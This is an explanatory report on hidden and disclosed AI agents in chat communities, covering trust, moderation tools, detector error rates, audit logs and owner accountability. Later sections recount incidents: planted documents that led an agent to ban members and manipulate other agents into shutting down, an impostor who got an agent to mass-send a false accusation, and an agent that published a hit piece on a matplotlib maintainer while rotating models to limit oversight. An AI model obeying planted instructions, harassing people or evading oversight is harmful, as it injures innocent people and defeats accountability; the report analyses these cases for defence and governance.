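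The three kinds of trust can also change independently. If Priya checks the certificate and finds that Tom's message was correct, she can rely on the message but may still trust Tom less, because he seemed to be speaking from knowledge he didn't have. He could regain her trust by explaining how he uses AI and checking his drafts more carefully. But if members learn that the channel has contained a hidden agent for months, no single colleague can restore their trust in it. They would want to know which other accounts are automated, and an assurance from the person who hid the first agent wouldn't be very convincing.

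The last kind of damage is that suspicion of agents spreads to messages written by people. The clearest sign of this comes from the Thanksgiving study, where 61% of the students in human-only threads who answered believed that someone was an AI. The notice in the consent form may have given them the idea, but the study had no comparison group without the notice. They might have been suspicious anyway, since by late 2026 most students would have encountered plenty of AI-written text.

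A vague notice such as "AI agents may participate in this server" could have the same effect, because members would know that any message might come from an agent but not which ones did. Labelling each automated account lets members check whether a message came from one, but it reassures them about unlabelled accounts only if they believe the labelling is reasonably complete.

*AI-Mediated Communication* (Jakesch, French and colleagues, 2019) suggests that mixed settings are particularly bad for trust. In three experiments with Airbnb hosts' profiles, participants distrusted hosts whose profiles they believed AI had written, but only when they thought they were looking at a mixture of AI-written and human-written profiles. Suspicion was enough to cause this, even without a label. A channel with both people and agents is also a mixture, so a member whose writing seems artificial could lose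 trust there that they would have kept in a channel without agents.

People also become more suspicious of bots in response to the news. *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?* (2026) analyses the query logs of Botometer, a public service that estimates how likely a Twitter account is to be automated. The logs cover over a million checks between 2020 and 2023. Checks spiked during crises on the platform, most sharply in 2022, when Elon Musk was disputing the number of bots on Twitter while buying the company. People may therefore become more suspicious of their own channel after a scandal elsewhere, even though nothing in the channel has changed.

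The accounts that Botometer users checked most often, though, had higher bot scores and were more likely to end up suspended, so the users' suspicions weren't random. These users could look at an account's posting history, whereas the students saw only a few short comments under a made-up name. This supports letting members see an account's age and past activity in a channel, although that would help less with an agent that uses an established person's account.

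Nobody has yet measured the spillover that matters most for a workplace or community, which is any change in how members treat colleagues they know to be human after a hidden agent is exposed. One Retraction Watch reader predicted an extreme version. They were willing to change their mind online only because they felt they were talking to a person, and said they would become "unpersuadable" if AI became common. If many r/changemyview members reacted like this, the forum would lose its purpose even if every remaining comment came from a human.

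### What unlabelled agents did to a discussion

Agents may also improve a discussion. Chakraborty and colleagues studied this possibility, and some of their results are encouraging.

The clearest benefit was that fewer people went unanswered. In the human-only threads, 63% of those who posted got no reply, compared with 27% in the threads with generic agents and 21% in those with persona agents. Students in the generic threads also felt more heard, rating this 5.1 out of 7, compared with 4.5 in the other two groups. But generic agents may have displaced some conversation between people. Students in those threads wrote an average of 0.35 replies each to other students, compared with 0.48 in the human-only threads and 0.50 in the persona threads.

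Chakraborty and colleagues argue that quick replies keep people in a discussion, because students who got one within five minutes usually posted again. The overall figures don't support a large effect. The share who posted again was 56% without agents, 55% with generic agents and 58% with persona agents. Someone who is still on the page five minutes later may be more likely to post again, whether or not they get a reply.

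The students' comments also covered a wider range of ideas when agents were present. The researchers scored how similar in meaning the human comments in each thread were, and the average fell from 0.40 without agents to about 0.30 with either kind of agent. Students in human-only threads kept returning to subjects such as football and dinners with friends, while those in threads with agents talked more about games, films and other holidays. The result is promising, but there were only three threads per condition, so one unusual thread could have shifted an average considerably.

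The findings on tone come from a separate simulation, in which GPT-5.2 continued 120 real Reddit discussions. Its comments were more positive than the original human comments and much less toxic, averaging about 0.03 for toxicity, compared with 0.11. They were also far more repetitive. On the same kind of similarity score, human discussions averaged 0.23, generic agents 0.54 and persona agents 0.46. So agents that repeat each other may still prompt people to say more varied things. No humans took part in the simulation, so it is unknown whether agents make people more polite. The researchers suggest testing next whether openly disclosed agents change the tone of a live discussion.

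Students in the live experiment knew that agents might be present, but nothing on the screen identified them. This partial disclosure was probably enough for a harmless topic, but it left room for a milder form of the deception on r/changemyview. The persona agents used "I" or "my" in 94% of their comments, compared with 7% for the generic agents, and often shared personal experiences they could not have had. A student moved by one of these stories couldn't tell that it was invented. Students came up with a similar range of ideas with the generic agents, which mostly asked questions, so the invented memories may not have been necessary.

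### The case for concealment

The best argument for hiding an agent is that people behave differently when they know about it. In an ordinary trial, patients don't know whether they are taking the drug or a placebo, because their expectations could affect the result. A researcher studying how persuasive AI is in a real community has a similar problem. If every AI comment on r/changemyview had carried a label, the study would have measured people's reactions to labelled AI, which a covert influence campaign wouldn't use.

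Patients in a blind trial agree to take part knowing they might get a placebo. The Zurich team could have sought similar consent. A reader of Retraction Watch, drawing on the ethicist Sissela Bok, suggested asking a community to consent to a type of deception without revealing the details. For example, members could vote on whether to allow undisclosed AI comments at some point in the next year, in return for a full explanation afterwards. The reader expected them to refuse, but argued that expecting a refusal is never a good reason not to ask.

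Researchers can also study the question with less deception or none. OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of r/changemyview, without posting anything to its members. The researchers in the Thanksgiving study told everyone that agents might be present. *Towards Designing Social Interventions For Online Climate Change Denialism Discussions* (2025) describes the use of partly disclosed bots in a community that strongly distrusts scientists. The accounts stated that they were research bots on their profiles, but not in each message. The researchers acknowledge that some members may not have realised the accounts were bots, and recommend that future studies use account labels.

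All of these alternatives have drawbacks. Researchers working from a downloaded copy can't see whether a new comment would earn a delta, and a general warning may make people suspicious of everyone, which changes the behaviour the study is meant to measure. So there may be facts about covert persuasion that researchers can't learn without deceiving people. That doesn't mean they should deceive them, particularly when the people at risk belong to a community that volunteers have spent years building.

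Another argument for concealment is that labels lead people to ignore good advice. If an agent correctly explains that a certificate has expired and an engineer dismisses the explanation because of the label, the team loses time. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues' results suggest that this prejudice can persist even after good experience. One reader of Retraction Watch went further, arguing that only the words should matter, especially in a community where everyone is pseudonymous.

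Whether an AI label should affect how much people trust a message depends on what the message asks them to believe. An engineer can check a certificate's expiry date regardless of who mentioned it, so discounting that message because of its author is a mistake. But if an account writes "I am a sexual assault survivor", readers have only the author's word, and the claim is worthless as testimony if the author is software. The same is true of "I restarted the server and it looks fine" if the person who posted it actually pasted in a model's guess. People have good reason to treat the label as evidence in these cases.

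A team that worries about prejudice against the agent can test for it openly. Members could agree that for two weeks, say, some answers to technical questions will appear under a neutral name, whether a colleague or the agent wrote them. They would rate each answer before the software revealed its author. This would show whether people undervalue the agent's answers, and everyone would have consented to the concealment. The trial should exclude personal matters and anything urgent, because people then need to know immediately whom they can ask about an answer.

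## What moderators need to run a community that includes agents

In a public community, members who suspect a hidden agent usually report it to a moderator, who may know little more than they do. Suppose Nadia moderates a Discord server for 3,000 amateur astronomers. An administrator who has since left added an agent called StarHelper, which has begun answering every question with four paragraphs, some of them wrong. Its owner could probably fix this in a minute by setting it to reply only when mentioned. But Nadia can't open its settings and doesn't know who owns it, so she can only remove it or put up with it.

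Such decisions fall to people like Nadia because Discord has always delegated rules, behaviour and access to each server's administrators and moderators, according to *Discord Unveiled* (2025). They often have little information to work with. *Bots can Snoop* (2024) cites an analysis of over 15,000 Discord chatbots, in which more than 40% asked for permission to read message history but fewer than 5% offered a privacy policy. Nadia can therefore find out that StarHelper is allowed to read old messages, but probably not what its owner does with them.

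### What moderators report

*There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing* (Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman, 2023) reports the most detailed interviews, with 15 volunteers who together moderated more than 100 subreddits (Reddit communities). The researchers sought out communities that restricted AI-generated content, whether posted by people or by fully automated accounts, so the findings don't represent moderators who welcome AI. Only 4% of the subreddits they examined had rules about such content, compared with 20% among the largest 1%.

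Checking a suspicious post takes much longer than generating one. A moderator of r/AskHistorians said they had to read such posts all the way through to judge them. Still, only three of the 15 moderators said AI content had increased their workload, and seven said there was less of it after their community adopted a rule on it. Rules probably work on people who want to be good members, but a moderator of r/explainlikeimfive pointed out that bots don't read them.

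Moderators also depended on Reddit's staff during large attacks. When automated accounts using ChatGPT flooded r/AskHistorians, its moderators had to report the attack and wait for the company to respond. A moderator of r/news said the staff's tools were much more sophisticated than those available to moderators.

To decide whether a post came from AI, the moderators looked at its wording, the account's history, factual errors and whether the style fitted the community. Most also used automated detectors but didn't trust them much. One detector flagged every poem in r/WritingPrompts as AI. Moderators of r/changemyview tried to talk to the user before deciding, and others might watch the account for a while, because they didn't want to ban someone who had written their own posts.

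Most of the moderators were nevertheless confident in their judgement, which worried Lloyd and colleagues. Other research has found that people's intuitions about AI writing are wrong in predictable ways, and newcomers and people writing in a second language could suffer most from these mistakes. The interviews date from the summer of 2023, and the signs that moderators relied on then are probably less useful now.

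*Altruism as Infrastructure* (2026) draws on interviews with 17 current and former volunteers who run a Facebook group of 226,900 members, which helps Bangladeshi students apply to universities abroad. One moderator said that checking a membership request takes at least 60 to 90 seconds, and that more than a thousand requests are sometimes waiting. At that rate, one person would need at least 17 to 25 hours to check 1,000 requests. The moderator wanted Facebook to detect bot accounts and let moderators reject 300 of them at once.

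These volunteers wanted help with repetitive work more than they wanted software to make decisions. One said the hardest part was reading an entire thread for context before approving or removing anything. Another suggested that AI could provide a short summary. This would save time, though a summary could leave out the remark that shows that an apparent insult is a joke between friends.

Moderators may also want stricter rules than the people they moderate. Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities*, surveyed 217 users of sites such as Reddit and Stack Exchange and interviewed 11. They suspect that heavily involved users favour tighter regulation and labelling, while less involved users are more willing to let content compete on quality. They also describe how unclear AI policies led to a moderation strike on Stack Exchange in 2023. A platform that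 relies on volunteer moderators can lose them if it doesn't involve them in setting its AI rules.

These three studies provide little information about what happens when a community openly admits an agent and then has to manage it. Wikipedia has been doing this with simpler bots since 2002.

### How Wikipedia approves a bot

Wikipedia requires approval for a bot before it starts work. The details differ between language editions, and this hypothetical application shows roughly how the process works on the English edition. Hana, an editor, wants a bot to replace dead links with archived copies.

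1. Hana creates a separate account, HanaLinkBot, and states on its user page that she operates it.
2. She files a public request that describes the task, the pages it affects, how fast the bot will edit and how closely she will supervise it.
3. Other editors ask questions, as do members of the Bot Approvals Group, volunteers with experience of bots. One asks what happens if a website is down for only an hour. Hana agrees that the bot will test each link several times over a week.
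4. A member of the group approves a trial of 50 edits. Editors check them and find that three lead to blank archive pages, so Hana corrects the program and runs a second trial.
5. The group approves the bot for this task only. The account then receives a bot flag, which lets editors filter its changes out of the list of recent edits.
6. If the bot later malfunctions, an administrator can block it until Hana has repaired it. Because it has its own account, she can go on editing under hers.

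If Hana later wants the bot to correct spelling too, she normally has to file another request. This stops a bot that people trust with one job from gradually taking on more. The named operator matters just as much, because an administrator who blocks the bot knows whom to ask about it.

The process examines each bot separately, so a trial may not reveal conflicts between bots. Some Wikipedia bots spent years undoing each other's edits, and many of these conflicts ended only after a 2013 change to how the site handled links between languages.

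### Which parts would work in a chat

A separate account, a named operator and a limited task would all transfer easily to Nadia's server. She could ask StarHelper's owner to agree to a task such as "answers questions in the beginners' channel when someone mentions it". The delay before approval wouldn't matter much, since a community that has managed without an agent can usually wait another week.

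The trial is harder to copy. HanaLinkBot does the same thing every time, so 50 edits are a fair sample of its behaviour. StarHelper writes a new answer to each question, and what members say to it can change its memory. Fifty good replies about telescopes are weak evidence of how it will respond to a member who is upset or trying to manipulate it. A trial should therefore include difficult cases that moderators write in advance.

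*Botender* (2025) describes a system for this kind of preparation, in which community members design an agent together and discuss test cases that raise questions about how it should behave. Discord groups used it for five days, and each had to deploy at least three tasks on its own server. Other members of those servers didn't help design the agents, so people who would have objected may not have been in the discussion.

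Approval should also lapse when the owner changes the model or gives the agent new tools. A Wikipedia administrator can compare a bot's edits with the task the community approved, but Nadia can't see when StarHelper's owner switches it to another company's model. She would have to rely on the owner to tell her, or on the platform to show the change in the agent's profile.

Mistakes also spread faster in a chat. Editors can restore an earlier version of an article, perhaps before many people have read the bad one. But if StarHelper wrongly tells 200 people that a particular filter is safe for looking at the Sun, deleting the message won't warn those who have already read it and gone outside. Moderators therefore need to be able to mute an agent before discussing the problem with its owner.

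A server run by three volunteers can't maintain an approvals group. A one-page questionnaire for the agent's operator, a week in a test channel and a pinned message naming the operator would provide most of the benefit. But only cooperative operators will fill in the questionnaire, so moderators still need other tools for agents added without permission.

### What the platforms provide

*A Party That Never Stops* (2025) explains Discord's main tool, its system of roles. Administrators give each role a set of permissions, such as sending messages or banning users, and can restrict individual channels. Nadia could use this to confine StarHelper to one channel, but she would have to check every role it holds, because an account gets the combined permissions of all its roles.

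Many servers also hide most channels from new members until they react to the rules with an emoji or type a command. This filters out careless visitors and crude spam bots, but an agent that can follow written instructions would pass easily.

Reddit announced several measures in March 2026, including the "App" labels for automated accounts. According to PPC Land, the company already removes an average of 100,000 bot accounts a day, often before any user sees their posts. Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* reports that accounts showing signs of automation may have to prove a person is behind them, initially by methods such as Face ID or a passkey. Reddit may restrict those that fail. The company decides which accounts to check, so moderators can report suspicions but can't count on a quick answer.

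Reddit has also made moderators' work harder by letting users hide their posting history. In January 2025, moderators complained that bot farms were using this feature to conceal coordinated activity. Account history was one of the main clues for the moderators whom Lloyd and colleagues interviewed. One moderator proposed that only accounts at least a year old should be able to hide their history. Showing a user's history only to moderators of communities where that user posts would protect everyone's privacy better.

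| Tool | Why a moderator needs it | What exists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A roster of agents and their owners | To know whom to contact | X requires an automated account's bio to name its operator. Telegram's member list can omit agents that people only mention |
| A ban from one channel | To keep a useful agent out of the wrong conversation | Discord's roles and channel permissions |
| Rate limits | To stop an agent from flooding a channel | Slack advises developers to build them. Discord's slow mode, which makes people wait between messages, has not applied to bots |
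| Bulk removal | To deal with hundreds of accounts at once | Reddit's staff remove accounts in large numbers. The Facebook moderators were still asking for a tool of their own |
| Reports from members | To hear about problems in channels nobody is watching | Facebook groups have a "report to admin" option. Reddit says it is making reports of suspected bots easier |
| Appeals | To correct mistakes | Reddit's announcement gave no specific safeguards against people who file hostile reports |

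The roster is probably the most useful of these for the least effort. A platform already records which app accounts are in a server and could list each one with its owner, the person who added it, its permissions and the date of its last message. With this roster, Nadia would have found StarHelper's owner in a few seconds, if the owner had kept the entry up to date.

Rate limits should count an owner's agents together. Otherwise someone with a limit of six messages an hour could add ten agents and post sixty.

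### When a detector flags a person

Moderators who can't identify agents from a roster may use a detector, but even a fairly accurate one can flag more people than agents.

Suppose a community receives 1,000 posts in a day, and agents wrote 20 of them. A detector catches 90% of the agents' posts and wrongly flags 5% of the other 980.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automated posts | 18 | 2 | 20 |
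| Posts by people | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 flagged posts are automated, or about 27%. The other 49 belong to people who have done nothing wrong. Human posts are so much more common that a small error rate among them produces more flags than a high detection rate among the few automated ones. If agents had written 200 of the posts, the same detector would have flagged 180 of them along with 40 human posts, and 82% of its flags would have been right. A detector that worked well during a bot attack could therefore cause a lot of harm if moderators left it on in an ordinary week.

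The same people may get flagged repeatedly. If the errors were random, a member who posted 20 times would have a 64% chance of at least one false flag. In practice, detectors tend to make more errors on people who write in a particular way. Suppose that 100 of the 980 human posts come from people writing in a second language, and the detector wrongly flags 20 of these. Those people would receive two fifths of the false flags despite writing only a tenth of the human posts.

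The detector is still useful for deciding what to read. At the Facebook moderators' pace of 60 to 90 seconds per post, someone could check the 67 flagged posts in under two hours, compared with about 17 hours or more for all 1,000. The detector would miss two automated posts, which most communities could tolerate.

Rereading flagged posts doesn't necessarily correct an AI-text detector's errors. People do little better than guessing when they judge whether an AI wrote a short text, so a moderator who sees only the post and the word "flagged" will probably agree with the detector too often. Moderators need different evidence, such as the account's past activity or the member's explanation. Asking a member about a post is also kinder than removing it, though an agent may be able to answer convincingly.

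Reports from members can provide some of this evidence. *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?* found that suspicion was more reliable for accounts that many people had checked independently than for those checked once. Multiple independent reports about an account therefore deserve attention, but reports made after someone has publicly called it a bot may add almost nothing to that accusation. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) cites a study of 140 art communities on Reddit, where suspicion of AI use sometimes went beyond the available evidence. Platforms should accept reports privately and show moderators whether each one came before or after a public accusation.

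A wrongly accused member may lose friendships built over years in the community, and other members may still doubt them after a moderator restores their post. Flags should therefore stay private, and moderators shouldn't ban anyone based on a detector score alone. In the example, banning every flagged author could remove up to 49 innocent people in a day.

### Agents that moderate

Agents can also do some of the moderating. Reddit's AutoModerator, a programmable bot that applies rules written by moderators, shows how much of this work is already automatic. Sun, Gaskin and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem*, studied 3,389 accounts that Reddit users had identified as bots. AutoModerator alone has posted more than 600 million comments since July 2015, and today it is over ten times as active as all the others combined. Among those others, bots that helped to govern particular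 communities have largely given way to bots that support governance across the platform. (The study probably undercounts covert bots, which may delete their accounts before enough users have voted on them.)

A moderator can read an AutoModerator rule and work out why it removed a post. A language model can handle cases that nobody wrote a rule for, but its decisions are harder to predict and explain. It may also have less information than a volunteer. In *The Gray Area* (2026), six models had to approve or remove comments based only on the comment and the subreddit's name, description and rules, whereas the Facebook moderators thought they had to read the whole thread.

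*It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) raises two longer-term concerns. Moderators may keep the model's instructions secret to stop people getting round them, which would leave members under rules they can't read. Volunteers who stop applying the rules themselves could also lose the knowledge of the community that made their judgement valuable. Having moderators decide a random sample of cases before they see the agent's answer would keep them in practice and show how often the agent was wrong.

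An agent can help moderators without removing anyone. In *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026), researchers worked with moderators of seven large subreddits to have chatbots talk to people who had posted toxic comments. A bad conversation with a chatbot may annoy someone, but it doesn't remove them from the community.

Removing members is much riskier, as the tenth case in Agents of Chaos shows. Someone planted a false ban list, and an agent removed members from the server because of it. The agent could have been excellent at recognising abuse and still have removed the wrong people, because it trusted the list without checking who had written it.

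Moderators would also be unwise to rely on such an agent to recognise when it needs help. Shapira and colleagues place the agents in their study at level 2 on a 0-to-5 scale of autonomy. These agents could carry out tasks such as managing files, but couldn't reliably tell when a task exceeded their competence and hand it to a person. The software around the agent therefore has to determine which decisions go to a human.

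| Action | Should it need a person's confirmation? |
| --- | --- |
| Flagging a message for review | No, because the member loses nothing |
| Hiding a message or muting an account for an hour | No, if the member gets a notice and a moderator can reverse it |
| Deleting messages permanently | Yes, because nobody may be able to restore them |
| Removing or banning a member | Yes, except where a moderator has already decided on that account |
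| Changing the rules, the ban list or someone's role | Yes, because one bad change can cause many bad removals |

Discord's roles can enforce part of this, since a higher role can modify a lower one. Administrators could put the agent's role below the human moderators' roles and not give it permission to ban. The agent would then propose a ban, and a person would carry it out.

The exception for accounts that a moderator has already banned is safe only if the software checks that a moderator banned them. Each entry on the ban list should include the stable ID of the person who added it, a reason and a date, and the agent shouldn't be able to edit the list. The software should hold for review any entry without that ID and any new batch that covers dozens of established members.

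In an attack by 300 suspected bots, confirming each account would be too slow, and a tired moderator would soon click without reading. The agent could mute all 300 for an hour, then present them in groups, with long-standing members listed separately. The moderator could reject the 280 new accounts together and look carefully at the other 20. If no moderator responds within the hour, the mute could continue for the new accounts but should end for the long-standing members.

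### How an appeal reaches a person

When an agent removes someone from a server, that person can no longer post there to complain, so the removal notice has to include a way to appeal that still works, such as a form or an address that the moderators read. The Reddit user who lost her Instagram account to a false flag had no human to appeal to. The notice should also state which rule the member broke, link to or quote the message, and disclose that an agent proposed the decision.

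If the team is large enough, a moderator who didn't approve the removal should hear the appeal. An agent can collect the relevant messages, but it shouldn't decide the case or filter out appeals it considers weak. If it removed someone because of a false ban list, it might reject their appeal because of the same list.

A successful appeal should also correct whatever caused the mistake. If Nadia readmits one member but leaves the planted list in place, the agent could remove that member again the next day, along with everyone else on the list. She needs to see all the removals that came from the list and be able to reverse them together.

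Appeals take time, which is a practical reason for moderators to be cautious about automatic removal. If the detector in the earlier example removed all 67 posts and the 49 wrongly accused authors each appealed, volunteers would spend about four hours a day on appeals, at five minutes per case. Checking the flags before removing anything would take less than half as long.

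## Records and responsibility when an agent does harm

An audit log stores what an agent did, when, and at whose request. Nadia can trace a wrongful ban to a planted list only if the log includes the agent's reading of that list. Even after a harmful post is deleted, the people it affected will want to know how it happened and who should put it right.

Slack's governance guide tells developers to log which channels an agent accessed, what it did, who triggered the request and which model it used. The guide also suggests metrics to track for each response. They answer only some of the questions that people ask after a harmful post:

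| Question | What the log needs | Slack's suggested metrics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which agent posted it? | The agent's ID | agent_id |
| Whose agent is it? | The owner at the time | Nothing |
| Who asked for it? | The requester's account ID and the request | user_id, without the request |
| What had it read? | The messages and files in its context, with their versions | Nothing, though the list of tools gives a hint |
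| Which model wrote it? | The model's name and version | model |
| Who approved it? | The approver's ID and the preview they saw | Nothing |
| What else did it do? | Every action, with its target | tools_called, which gives only the tools' names |

Most of these metrics track speed, cost and reliability, and Slack doesn't present them as a complete audit log. A developer who logged only these metrics would have no date, channel or message ID to match an entry to the post that someone complained about. Logging channels and actions as well, as the guide recommends, would fix part of this, but the log would still omit the owner and the approver.

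Two of the metrics could also mislead an investigator. Slack describes user_id as the "User in the interaction", but if Priya makes a request, Tom changes it and Ines approves the result, user_id could refer to any of them. The "outcome" metric records whether the agent accomplished what the user asked for, so the outcome is "success" even if the user asked for a false accusation and the agent posted it.

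Cheng and colleagues define accountability as being able to attribute and explain the decisions of both humans and AI. By that standard, a log of the agent's actions should also include the decisions of whoever set its goals, widened its access or approved its message. Slack's Audit Logs API, which records changes that administrators make, can supply records of some of these decisions.

### Recording what an agent read

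The tenth case in Agents of Chaos, the one with the false ban list, shows why a log needs more than a link to each document. A non-owner persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server. Ash saved a link to it in its memory, but the non-owner could keep editing the linked page.

The non-owner then added "holidays", each with its own rules. On "Agents' Security Test Day", for example, Ash was supposed to manipulate other agents into shutting down. To trigger this, someone only had to ask Ash what day it was and tell it to check the constitution.

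An investigator who read that request in a log would see a harmless question. The saved link would open the document's current version, which might no longer include the holiday. The log therefore has to record which version the agent read and, ideally, who last edited it.

The most reliable way to record what an agent read is to keep a copy of every version. Storing only a hash, a short code that software calculates from the text, takes less space. If anyone alters the text, its hash changes, so a stored hash can confirm that a surviving copy is the one the agent read. It can't restore a deleted copy.

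The agent shouldn't be able to edit the log either, which rules out using OpenClaw's daily memory logs. The gateway should write the audit log to separate storage.

### Tracing a false accusation

Suppose an agent called Build Agent posts this in #releases: "Last night's build failed because Ravi turned off certificate renewal." Ravi did nothing of the kind, and he complains to Lena, who administers the workspace. She searches the log for the message's ID and finds the task that produced it:

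| Time | Event | Account | Detail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14:27 | Request | Tom, U204 | Through the company's request form: "Find out who turned off certificate renewal and tell #releases" |
| 14:28 | Read | Build Agent, A17 | The build log and version 9 of the page "Server changes" |
| 14:30 | Approval | Tom, U204 | Approved the text, from a preview that listed no sources |
| 14:31 | Post | Build Agent, A17 | Message M5530 in #releases, which has 40 members |
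| 14:31 | Ticket | Build Agent, A17 | Ticket 771 for Ravi: "Turn certificate renewal back on" |

Each entry also includes the model's version and the agent's owner, here the platform team.

Lena opens version 9 of "Server changes", which records that Ravi turned off renewal in March, but on a test server unrelated to the failed build. The agent had applied a true statement to the wrong machine. Tom had assumed when he asked his question that somebody was to blame, and he approved the answer without seeing where it came from.

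Lena can now post a correction in #releases, where the 40 members may have read the accusation. She also finds ticket 771, which Ravi hadn't known about and which repeats the mistake. The platform team can add sources to the preview so that the next approver can check them.

Now suppose that the request form doesn't pass on the identity of the person using it. Two entries change:

| Time | Event | Account | Detail |
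| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14:27 | Request | Request form, U001 | "Find out who turned off certificate renewal and tell #releases" |
| 14:30 | Approval | Request form, U001 | Approved the text, from a preview that listed no sources |

Lena can still find the misread page, correct the post and close the ticket. But she can't tell whether the requester made an honest mistake or knew that the page would lead the agent to blame Ravi. She also can't tell whether one person both requested and approved the post. If this is the third such accusation in a month, she has no way to connect it to the other two. She could ask the channel who did it, but anyone who had meant to harm Ravi would be least likely to answer, and Ravi would be left wondering about all his colleagues.

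### Tying an agent to a person

The simplest way to make someone answerable for an agent is to register an owner. Whoever installs the agent names a responsible person or organisation, and the platform stores that name with the agent's account. The platform should ask the named owner to accept, so that people can't register agents in a colleague's name without consent. It also needs to keep a record of past owners, because the person responsible when the harm happened may have since left. A team is less likely than a single employee to become unreachable, but someone on the team has to read the complaints.

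An agent identifier is a code that stays with one agent wherever it acts. Because the log and the ticket system both record A17, Lena can connect the ticket to the post even if the agent's display name is different in each. If a company runs ten copies of the agent, each needs its own code so that people and agents can tell them apart. Shapira and colleagues describe how Ash mistook its own earlier messages in a shared Discord channel for those of a second copy of itself, and began posting its source code to compare with the other copy's. If the gateway had marked Ash's messages with its identifier, the model's input would at least have shown which ones were its own.

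Delegated permission also names the user whose authority the agent is using. For example, Priya could let Build Agent create tickets for 30 days. The ticket system would issue a credential that names both Priya and the agent, allows only ticket creation, and expires when the 30 days are up. An "on behalf of" label shows readers this relationship, while the credential lets the ticket system verify it. The credential doesn't identify the requester, so if Tom asks for a ticket and the agent uses Priya's permission, the log has to name both Tom and Priya.

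Shapira and colleagues review several proposals for such identifiers. Shavit and colleagues (2023) list seven practices for deploying agents safely, including unique identifiers that people can trace to a responsible human. Kolt (2025) draws on the law governing people who act for others and proposes identifiers together with logging and real-time surveillance. Chan and colleagues (2025) call for shared technical protocols, comparable to the one that secures web connections, to attribute each action to an agent or a person and help people report and reverse harm.

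Feng and colleagues observe that users can't see or control infrastructure of this kind. Ravi gains little from an identifier unless he can click on it and find out where to complain.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. According to Shapira and colleagues, it prioritises standards for agent identity, authorisation and security. These priorities don't specify what an identifier must contain or who may look up the owner. Shapira and colleagues leave open whether today's agents could support such standards. NIST isn't a regulator, so companies would generally have to follow its standards only if a law or a contract required it.

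### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

The same month, an agent called MJ Rathbun published a blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. According to Willison (2026), the agent used the GitHub account crabby-rathbun to propose a small performance improvement in response to a task labelled "Good first issue", and Shambaugh closed the proposal. The agent replied with a link to the post, which accused him of prejudice.

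Shambaugh explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that matplotlib requires a human in the loop for new code to limit the burden on its volunteers. He had also written up this task so that a beginner could learn from it. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to use anyway. Even so, about a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent, mostly where people had linked directly to its post.

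GitHub's public record established which account was involved and when it was active. Shambaugh used this data to show that the account had worked day and night for 59 hours and had published the attack eight hours in. He considers this good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously. The pattern of activity does suggest that software was running the account, but someone could have sent the agent a single instruction during those hours without leaving a trace on GitHub. Shambaugh acknowledged at the time that he couldn't tell whether the agent's operator had directed the attack.

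At first, nobody claimed the agent. AI Incident Database's *MJ Rathbun* (2026) lists an "Unknown deployer". Shambaugh asked people running OpenClaw agents to check whether it was theirs, and proposed a way for the owner to come forward anonymously. The owner would show that they controlled one of the agent's accounts by sending him a unique key and then posting the same key from that account.

The operator did come forward in mid-February, without giving a name. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports the operator's version of events:

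- The agent ran on OpenClaw, on its own virtual machine, with timed jobs to find projects and submit code.
- It switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything it did.
- The operator gave it little guidance, with messages such as "Respond how you want".
- The operator neither asked for the attack nor read it before the agent published it.
- When the agent reported negative feedback, the operator told it to act more professionally.

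The operator also published the agent's personality file, which described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions and not to stand down. One of the few limits was "Don't be an asshole." A copy released afterwards doesn't prove what the file contained on the night of the attack, because the agent could edit it. Shambaugh had asked for the file's history, which might have shown this.

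None of this has been independently confirmed. The agent kept running for six days after the attack, and the operator hasn't clearly explained why. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026) reports that the operator then deleted the agent's virtual machine, which probably destroyed any records on it.

Some journalists were more sceptical about the agent's independence. Gizmodo's *It's Probably a Bit Much to Say This AI Agent Cyberbullied* found some of the coverage too credulous, and 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* refers to an "alleged" AI agent. According to Slashdot, Shambaugh puts the chance that a human was posing as the AI at 5%, and thinks the agent most likely researched and wrote the post on its own. The operator's story fits that view, but an operator who had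 ordered the attack would have reason to tell the same story.

Shambaugh compares the affair with an error by Ars Technica, a news site that attributed AI-fabricated quotes to him in its coverage. The site withdrew the article and admitted the error, and its reporter apologised. Both episodes involved AI-written text about him and happened within days of each other, but readers knew whom to hold responsible only in the Ars Technica case. He wants rules on identifying agents, tracing their owners and making operators liable, which platforms would have to enforce.

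Owners can be traceable without being publicly named. Publishing names could expose a hobbyist to mass harassment over an agent's clumsy mistake, and some people have good reasons to stay pseudonymous. GitHub or Discord could hold the owner's identity privately, forward complaints, and reveal the name only through a legal process. This would create a database that thieves would want, and a determined attacker could register with false details. It would still help with owners who are careless rather than malicious, as MJ Rathbun's owner was, by their own account.

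### A false accusation on an impostor's orders

The eleventh case in Agents of Chaos shows that responsibility can be unclear even when everyone knows the agent's owner. Natalie, one of the researchers, copied the display name of Ash's owner, Chris. She told Ash that someone called "Haman Harasha" was trying to harm him and all Jews, and told it to warn all of its email contacts and get other agents to write about this on Moltbook. (The name is apparently a joke, since it is Hebrew for "Haman the wicked", the villain of the Book of Esther.)

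Ash sent the accusation to its full mailing list and beyond. It couldn't post on Moltbook, but only because its account was temporarily suspended for an unrelated reason. Within minutes, several participants contacted Natalie to ask about the message.

If Ash's log had stored display names, it would have listed Chris as the person who ordered the accusation, and an investigator would have had what looked like solid evidence against an innocent man. The missing name in Lena's log at least makes it obvious that she doesn't know who was responsible. A wrong name is worse than a missing one, so the log has to store the account ID.

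### Who should answer for what

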